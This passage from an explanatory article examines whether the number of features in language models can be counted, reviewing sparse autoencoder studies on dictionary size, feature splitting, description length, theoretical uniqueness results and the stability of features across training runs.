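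Templeton and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features again scored significantly higher on average. McDougall and colleagues had a model sort passages into those that activate an entry and those that don't. Entries that rarely activate scored slightly higher than those that activate often, and using a larger dictionary made no significant difference.

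These averages don't measure the share of features that are interpretable. An average accuracy of 74% could mean that every feature scored 74%, or that half scored 98% and the other half did no better than guessing. The results support the claim that features are easier to label than neurons, but they don't show how many of Claude 3 Sonnet's 12 million live features have a clear meaning.

Automatic scores can also be too high. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. This can happen if the test mixes passages that activate the feature with random ones. Few random passages contain "stop", so the label sorts nearly all of them correctly, although it would fail on "bus stop". Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more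 specific. The steady scores for larger dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* are therefore weak evidence that the additional entries are as easy to understand as those in smaller dictionaries.

OpenAI acknowledged in its list of limitations that many of the GPT-4 features activate with no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

An SAE can produce a dictionary even from a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the dictionary's entries responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them easy to label. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary sets of passages that the team couldn't make sense of. The features from the trained model had a richer structure that shuffling destroyed, but an easy label alone doesn't show that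 a model has learned a concept.

The best evidence that a feature affects a model's behavior comes from changing the feature's activation. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. But researchers have done such experiments on only a tiny fraction of the millions of features.

### Projections of a billion and more

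Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company believes there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He gave no calculation and didn't say how small a model he meant or what counts as one concept. He also credited Anthropic with finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that figure includes the dead entries. The 12 million live ones would be 1.2% of a billion.

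A billion features would be about 24,000 for each of the 42,000 lemmas that a typical 20-year-old knows. Even if every lemma had 100 features for its various senses and contexts, those features would make up less than half a percent of the billion. The rest would have to represent names, fixed phrases, very specific situations or things for which people have no concept.

OpenAI gave a higher projection, writing that "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features" to map all the concepts in the most advanced models. The remark directly follows its finding that GPT-4, when run on activations rebuilt from 16 million entries, performs like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This loss in performance is a good reason to think 16 million entries are too few, but it doesn't show how many would be enough.

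It is also possible that no dictionary would be large enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing power:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here the error is a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, and C is the computing power used for the SAE as a fraction of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The formula gives an error of 0.19 when C is one thousandth. Using as much computing power for the SAE as for GPT-4 would reduce this only to about 0.15, and no amount of computing power would bring it below 0.09. These predictions are rough because they go far beyond the amounts of computing power in the team's plot. One explanation the team considered for the minimum of 0.09 is that activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that an SAE can't easily describe.

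Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has and wouldn't know how to tell if they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, even for the one layer they studied. They believed that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also questioned whether finding "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

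Their evidence that features are missing is more concrete than Amodei's or OpenAI's. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them, because dictionaries tend to leave out concepts that are rare in text. This shows that the dictionary is an incomplete list of what the model knows about, but not that the model has a separate feature for each missing borough. The team pointed out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. If models represent many things this way, a model could know about a billion things with far fewer than a billion features.

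The table lists dictionary sizes, along with live features where the researchers reported them. "K" means thousands. Each size is for a single dictionary, not a whole collection.

| Model | Dictionary size | Live features | Layers covered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | 512 to 131,072 | 3,928 of 4,096 in the main dictionary | The only layer | October 2023 |
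| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | About 1.0 million | Middle layer | May 2024 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 4,194,304 | About 2.7 million | Middle layer | May 2024 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 33,554,432 | About 12 million | Middle layer | May 2024 |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | About 15 million | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | June 2024 |
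| Gemma 3, five models (McDougall and colleagues) | 16K to 1 million | – | Every layer up to 256K; four layers at 1 million | December 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Goodfire) | Not stated | – | One layer | February 2026 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models (*Qwen-Scope*) | 32K to 131K | Nearly all, in almost every dictionary | Every layer | May 2026 |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned, three models (He and colleagues) | 16K to 65K | – | Every layer of two models, nine layers of the third | June 2026 |

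## Does the number of features settle as dictionaries grow?

The number of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet hasn't settled yet, since each larger dictionary had more live features than the one before. The largest dictionary had many dead entries, but these probably reflect how Anthropic trained it, and they don't show that the model has no more features to find.

A larger dictionary may add entries for things the smaller one missed, such as an obscure London borough, or it may split an existing entry, such as one for San Francisco, into several. New content should run out eventually, because a model of finite size can't hold information about infinitely many things, but splitting might never end. A count that rises only through splitting is a poor measure of how much a model contains.

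### Which concepts get a feature of their own

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by putting a concept in a prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person decided whether any label referred specifically to the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists failed, while one that added "especially Richard Feynman" barely passed. The 60% coverage of London boroughs comes from this test, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough and tens of streets in many of them.

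To find out which concepts a dictionary misses, the team took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency threshold, at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature, was similar in all four categories and followed a simple rule:

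threshold frequency ≈ 1 ÷ number of live features

The rule gives a threshold of about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, once in 2.7 million for the middle one and once in 12 million for the largest. The true threshold was always slightly lower. When the team rescaled the results by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

If the rule continues to hold, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens will get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion live features. With the same share of dead entries as Anthropic's largest dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion entries in total. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, training would also take about 80 times as much data as Anthropic's dictionary did.

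Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, doubling the number of features halves the frequency of the rarest concept it learns. The number of features would keep growing until the model had no rarer concepts to represent, much as the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text under Herdan's law.

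The SAE's training text closely resembled the model's own, so the team couldn't tell which text determines what gets a feature. This matters for counting because, if it is the SAE's text, training the SAE on more writing about London would add boroughs to the dictionary without any change to the model. The word search was also imperfect, since it counted the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal.

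### From one San Francisco to eleven

The other kind of growth is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones that point in similar directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues also found new content in the same part of the two larger dictionaries, a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

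Some splits reflect real distinctions. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found that a single weekday feature in a 768-entry dictionary for GPT-2 Small became separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. Anyone counting concepts would want to count each day separately. But Bricken and colleagues had found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, though a person who knows the letter has presumably learned it only once.

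An SAE can also gain entries by combining features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both describe every coloured shape, but the smaller dictionary needs two active entries for each shape and the larger one needs one.

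The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with nine entries, just as it was lower with a single vet-bill entry than with separate entries for dog and debt. If blue and square each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is 1.41λ for the combined entry and 2λ for separate ones. The feature count goes up by half even though the network hasn't learned anything more.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) extended this reasoning to very wide dictionaries. Whenever two entries are active for one data point, a new entry pointing directly at that point can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller penalty. If the dictionary is wide enough, one optimal solution therefore has a separate entry for every data point. An SAE trained on 8 billion activations could then use 8 billion entries, which would make its dictionary a list of its training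 data.

A shorter dictionary can be as good as a longer one if many data points lie along the same line from a common starting point, because one entry can cover the whole line at different strengths. Points very close to the starting point need no entry. Dorrell trained a 30-entry dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four entries became active, one for each arm. So splitting can stop, but only if the activations fall into a limited number of directions.

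The penalty also works against keeping a broad feature alongside its narrower versions. Every Labrador is a dog, so a Labrador feature would be active only when a dog feature is. Dorrell shows that no optimal dictionary contains such a pair, whatever the angle between them. The SAE can reduce its loss by turning them into non-overlapping categories, such as "Labrador" and "dog other than a Labrador". This explains why a broad feature seems to disappear when it splits, so its disappearance isn't evidence that the model lacks the broad concept.

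### How much of a larger dictionary is new

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how new content and finer divisions of existing content compete for dictionary entries. They assume that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so frequencies fall faster when α is larger. If each feature is either present or absent, one entry is enough to reconstruct it and a second would be wasted, so a dictionary with N entries captures N features.

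Some features may instead vary continuously, like a position on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with 4 entries, or with 8 or 24 that each handle a shorter arc, and its loss keeps falling slightly as it adds more. Suppose that the loss on such a feature falls as 1/n^β when the SAE gives it n entries. The number of features found, D, then depends on the dictionary size N in one of two ways:

D(N) ∝ N, if β is greater than α

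D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)), if β is less than α

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large captures only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured just 3 million features. Nearly all the other entries divided the continuous feature more finely.

Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real models, because nobody has measured α or β for one. Their evidence favors the first case, in which the number of features found grows with the number of entries. They trained SAEs on artificial features that varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic. These SAEs gained almost nothing from adding entries beyond about two per dimension. If thousands of entries were dividing up a single feature, many would point in almost the same direction,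 but few live entries in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 did.

If the frequencies of Claude 3 Sonnet's concepts follow Zipf's law, halving the frequency a concept needs to get its own feature doubles the number of concepts that qualify. The number of concepts with their own feature would then have grown in proportion to the number of live features, despite feature splitting. If frequencies fall faster, for example as 1/i^1.5, where i is a concept's frequency rank, halving the required frequency adds only about 59% more concepts. Determining which is true requires a separate measurement of how common the model's concepts are.

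### When is a split worth it?

An SAE's loss charges for active entries but nothing for a longer dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to charge for both, using the principle of minimum description length. They imagine sending a friend the sparse codes for a model's activations, along with the decoder that turns the codes back into activations. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. The friend needs the decoder only once, so its cost becomes negligible over a large amount of text. The remaining cost per token is at most about

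bits = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits for each entry's strength and D is the dictionary size. The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which entry is active, and it rises as the dictionary grows.

One dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on an average token. Describing an activation with this dictionary takes about 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for each strength. Sending the activation's original 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but would lose less detail. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits by the same formula. The shortest description is somewhere between these extremes, so minimum description length can favour a dictionary of limited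 size where sparsity alone would not.

The same principle can be used to decide whether to add an entry for the combination of two features that sometimes occur together. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of texts. A dictionary can have two entries, A and B, or three: "A only", "B only" and "both". An entry's description length is the average number of bits needed to report whether it is on or off.

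| A and B occur together in | Active entries per text, two-entry dictionary | Active entries per text, three-entry dictionary | Bits per text, two-entry dictionary | Bits per text, three-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts, as expected by chance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of texts | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries, so the split always improves sparsity. But it saves bits only if A and B occur together in more than about 2.5% of texts, or two and a half times as often as chance would predict. This matches a sensible view of concepts, in which "vet bill" deserves an entry if dogs and debts often come up together, and otherwise "dog" and "debt" are enough.

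But the principle doesn't always select the simpler parts. If every picture shows exactly one of three colours and one of three shapes, all equally often, the six basic entries take 5.5 bits per picture and the nine combinations take 4.5. The combinations take fewer bits because a full set of them makes the six basic entries unnecessary. Minimum description length gives a clear reason to stop splitting, but the dictionary it selects may still differ from the one a person would choose.

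Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing equally accurate SAEs. The SAE with the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes, which could be part of several digits. Sparser SAEs had entries that looked like whole digits copied from the training set, and less sparse ones had small fragments. They didn't run the same search on a language model.

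### The case that no count is privileged

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of atomic features, which can't be broken down further. The size of such a set would be the model's natural feature count. They examined eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding entries from a larger dictionary and checking whether the smaller one then reconstructs activations more accurately. If an entry improves accuracy, it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked and is called novel. If it reduces accuracy, it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. Such an entry is called a reconstruction feature, and it can replace similar entries in the smaller dictionary.

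Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Bussmann and Leask sorted entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, they called an entry novel if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They give detailed results for the dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries. In the larger one, 657 entries were novel, and 628 of these improved the smaller dictionary when added individually. Of the other 879 entries, 598 made it worse. One novel entry responds to "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to "suggest", "note" and "report".

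The number of dissimilar entries didn't level off in the range Bussmann and Leask studied. They built a combined dictionary by going through the separate ones from smallest to largest and adding only entries that weren't too similar to those already included. It had 1,425 entries after the first two dictionaries and 40,214 after the one with 49,152 entries. Between those two points, the size of the largest source dictionary increased 32-fold and the number of dissimilar entries increased 28-fold.

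Dissimilar entries don't always represent new content, though. If blue and square are at right angles and equally strong, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 to each, barely above the 0.7 threshold, so it counts as a reconstruction feature. A combination of three such parts, like "large blue square", has a similarity of only 0.58 to each and counts as novel. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. Some of the 40,214 entries are probably combinations of this kind.

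Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from an average of four of them. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split the feature for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

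GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time when given only descriptions of the feature's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that larger dictionaries contain many combinations of features already in smaller ones.

However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions on average. The other 45% may include something specific to Einstein, since a model that represents him has to distinguish him from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. The experiment shows that much of a large dictionary is redundant, but not that the 49,152 directions are just combinations of 2,304 parts.

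Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose whatever size suits their task. They tested only two small models and no dictionary close in size to Anthropic's largest. They say they don't know whether canonical units exist. Their results are stronger evidence that SAEs fail to find such units than that the units don't exist, since a model could have a definite set of features that SAEs recover badly.

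### The case for a definite set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definite set can exist even though dictionaries of different sizes disagree. They begin by assuming that a model's representation of a text x is a sum of M "atomic" features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

or f(x) = Az(x) for short. Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ(x) is its strength in the text. At most K features are active in any one text. The directions also have to differ enough that one can work out the strengths from the sum, and the same condition applies to any rival dictionary.

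By their uniqueness theorem, no rival dictionary, however large, can describe every text exactly with fewer than K active entries at a time. A rival with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active entries for some texts. A rival with exactly M entries and at most K active at a time must be the same dictionary in a different order. The number of features is then a property of the model rather than the researcher's choice.

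This seems to contradict the colour-and-shape example, in which nine entries replaced six and half as many were active. The results differ because the theorem also requires that features occur in all combinations and that their strengths vary freely. One "blue square" direction is enough if every picture is exactly as blue as it is square, but if some are intensely blue and only roughly square, the activation points in a different direction for each mixture, and no finite list of combinations can reproduce them all exactly. The same condition distinguishes the theorem from Dorrell's limit of one entry per data point, which assumes a finite set of data. The theorem shows that atomic features would be unique if they existed, but, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they exist.

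Real dictionaries are probably much shorter than M and are never exact. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. If pᵢ is the share of texts in which feature i is active, then a dictionary of m entries is certain to contain a close match for that feature whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. So a larger dictionary should keep the common features that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. The SAE has to allow the right number of active entries, and its training text has to show features separately often enough to tell them apart.

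The theorem's guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², the number of features it covers is roughly the square root of the dictionary size, or about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072 entries if C is 1. Under Zipf's law, it may cover none. For example, if there were ten times as many features as dictionary entries, the features beyond the dictionary would together be 2.3 times as frequent as the most common feature, so no feature would qualify unless C were well below 1. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the case rests mainly on experiments.

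### Testing the recovery principle

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2, using 90 million texts. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, typically for use in search. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, doubling in size each time.

In the dictionaries of 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the other model had a match in every larger dictionary. If larger dictionaries only split or combined the features in smaller ones, few features should survive unchanged. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

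However, a match only required a cosine similarity of 0.7, and "blue" and "blue square" can reach 0.707, so some features that seemed to persist may have matched a combination that contains them. Peng and colleagues also compared when features activate, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that 59.7% and 66.4% persisted. This test is harder to pass by accident and should catch most splitting, because a feature that had split into three equally common versions would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with each.

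Dictionaries trained on different texts also shared features, with between 26% and 59% of the directions matching across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method for finding the directions in which data varies most, the typical figure was 1% and the highest was 15%. This supports the idea that the features come partly from the model, but at least 41% of the directions in each comparison had no match. Two researchers who train dictionaries of the same size on different texts would therefore report the same count, even though their lists of features differ a great deal.

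The most surprising prediction was that a broad feature that disappears when it splits should return in a larger dictionary. If "pet", "dog" and "cat" are all atomic features, a dictionary with room for one feature will learn a general pet feature. With room for two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no entry is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three atomic features, and the general pet feature should return.

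Peng and colleagues found this pattern in features for the first letters of words. The table shows how often the Google model's main feature for words beginning with "a" was active on words with four different openings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of the general feature for words beginning with "a". In the largest, the general feature returned, and each of these openings also had its own feature. Across sets of features for word openings, places and species, the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering features at every level. The largest dictionary for the Google model contained 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features, including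 pairs linking music to jazz and jazz to John Coltrane.

Dictionary size may not have been the main cause, because the larger SAEs were also allowed more active entries at once. The limit was 32 for the four smallest dictionaries, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller dictionaries to match, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared in the middle. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active entries.

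That would fit with Dorrell's result, which applies to SAEs penalized for every active entry. An SAE with a fixed limit can use any number of entries up to that limit without penalty, so it should be less likely to drop the general feature. It would also mean that Anthropic's penalty was too strong, as Peng and colleagues believe. They regard the specific San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet as mixtures that share a direction for the region.

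Even so, the experiments don't determine the true M, which is probably very large, and the researchers chose the number of entries in each dictionary. The tests cover only two embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, which Anthropic's dictionaries describe.

### A network where counts level off

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so some researchers have tested dictionary growth on networks with simple, known tasks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues compared counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained a 64-neuron network on three small logic tasks, each of which depends on whether a group of four bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs on the network with dictionaries of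 32 to 1,024 entries, or half to 16 times the number of neurons.

They didn't count entries directly. They first calculated pᵢ, each entry's share of the total activation across all samples, and then the number of "effective features":

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_D ln p_D)

If four entries each have a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Rare and weak features therefore add little to F.

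With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising across all the sizes tested, which the paper attributes to the SAE splitting single features into artificial pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. So the number settles for at least one network and one way of counting.

The plateau is harder to apply to language models. An effective count can level off while the number of rare features keeps rising, and most of the growth in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries came from rare concepts. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 entries were active at one position, but the effective count was 5,600. Bereska and colleagues also found that the effective count changes with the SAE's settings, and they recommend using it to compare networks measured in the same way rather than as an absolute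 number.

Their result also appears to conflict with the one from embedding models. In the toy network, too little pressure towards sparsity made the count grow, while Peng and colleagues attribute splitting to too much pressure. Both may be right, because the pressure works differently in the two experiments. A penalty on total activation can turn off unneeded entries, whereas a tight limit on the number of active entries makes the SAE more likely to combine several features in one entry. But this leaves no agreed value for "enough sparsity", so a researcher can't know whether a plateau comes from the network or from the sparsity setting.

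### What would decide between the two cases

The most direct test would be to repeat the experiments of Peng and colleagues on the residual stream of a large chat model, using dictionaries with millions of entries and several limits on how many can be active at once. If Peng and colleagues are right, a general San Francisco feature should return alongside the specific ones, and the specific directions should become less alike. In their dictionaries, the typical similarity between features for different openings with "a" fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 entries to 0.008 at 131,072. If Leask and colleagues are right, larger dictionaries should keep producing new combinations, and no setting should bring the broad features back permanently.

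To test whether the Einstein feature is atomic or a combination, researchers could also look for texts in which its "scientist" and "German" parts vary independently, and then check whether strengthening one part alone changes the model's answers as expected. If the parts always rise and fall together and the model never uses them separately, it is reasonable to count Einstein as one feature. If they vary independently, the uniqueness theorem supports counting the parts instead.

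Neither test would produce a total for a large model, because its rarest features fall below the frequency threshold of every dictionary trained so far. It would be more practical to test a small language model trained on a limited range of text. If that model has a definite set of features, a dictionary several times larger than the set should contain many dead entries and duplicates, and the number of distinct features should stay the same when researchers change the dictionary size, sparsity setting or text sample.

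## Does a mind or a model have definite units to count?

If a language model has a definite set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Likewise, if a person has a definite set of concepts, asking the same questions twice should bring up the same concepts. Researchers have tried both, and in each case the second attempt missed some of what the first had found. This could mean that definite units don't exist, or that each attempt finds only some of them.

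### Two training runs, two dictionaries

An SAE begins with random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in another to maximize the average similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted an entry as shared if both methods paired it with the same entry and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 on both.

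Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of 131,072 entries each for Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs from separate training runs on a single layer of Pythia-160M, a small model. About 35% of the features in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine SAEs therefore contained at least roughly 120,000 different features, nearly four times as many as any one of them.

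Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, although shared features had better labels on average. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted the feature's activity. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words.

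Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found better agreement between runs in a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% had a match in 5% of them or fewer. Some of the improvement may come from the smaller dictionaries and a looser test, which compared only decoder directions.

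The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic labelling still gave many features high scores. A feature's reappearance is therefore better evidence that it belongs to the model than a good label is.

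Counting only stable features doesn't give a definite number, because the count depends partly on how researchers train the SAE. For this layer of GPT-2, an SAE with a fixed number of active entries had about 8,600 stable features and explained 89% of the variance. An SAE with a dictionary of the same size, but with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active entries, had about 13,300 stable features and explained 83%.

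Studies of stability also conflict. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched entries of SAEs with a fixed number of active entries. They found these SAEs more consistent than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that such comparisons depend on what researchers vary between runs and which features they count. They add that different numbers of dead features may explain part of the conflict.

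Brzozowski and Chung also examined a method that had seemed to make dictionaries much more stable. It started every run from the same set of directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When they gave each run different starting directions, the method's dictionaries agreed less than ordinary ones did. Tying each entry's encoder weights more closely to its decoder direction does seem to help. In *Aligned Training* (2026), this made separate runs agree more for both kinds of SAE.

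Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for the remaining disagreement is that the unstable features in different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, but each run divides that region differently. To show how this could happen, they created 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while an entry for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In a case like this, researchers can establish that the plane exists but not how many features lie in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

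### How well do random directions do?

A feature could also reappear in every run without being something the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But even with the right number of entries, one type recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

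They also compared ordinary SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B with SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The restricted SAEs did almost as well on three common tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of recognizing a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
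| Changing one fact about a thing while keeping others, such as Paris's country but not its language | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs were less random than they sound, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Each SAE had 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If those directions start evenly spread, the nearest one to any given feature will have a similarity of about 0.1 to it, and turning it by 37 degrees can raise that to nearly 0.7. That is almost enough to count as a match in Paulo and Belrose's test. SAEs with fixed random directions did worse, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 at changing facts.

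Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs. That seems right, but the results are still a problem for anyone counting features, because researchers would normally use these tests to show that an entry should be counted.

### Neurons as the unit

Neurons don't depend on an SAE, so everyone who examines GPT-2 XL finds the same 307,200. The architecture gives one reason to use them as the unit, since the nonlinear step in each layer acts on every neuron separately but not on arbitrary directions in the same space. Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons are good units for explaining behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "have" than "has". They then kept the neurons that contributed most to this difference and set every other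 neuron to its average activity.

Keeping about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons preserved almost all of the preference. An explanation in terms of SAE features needed about as many units as one in terms of neurons. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the output of the whole block, after the model has mixed the neurons' activity together. Explanations based on that output need about 100 times as many units.

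Neurons can be good units for tracing a computation even if each one doesn't stand for a single concept. Cammarata makes the stronger claim that most neurons have one main job. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood.

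Counting each neuron's two poles separately doubles the total to 614,400 for GPT-2 XL, or about 15 per lemma. The two poles can have different effects. In the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of one model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies.

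The estimate of 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards these as offshoots of one job. He also describes a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He acknowledges that the percentage changes with how much weak activity one includes and what one views as "one thing".

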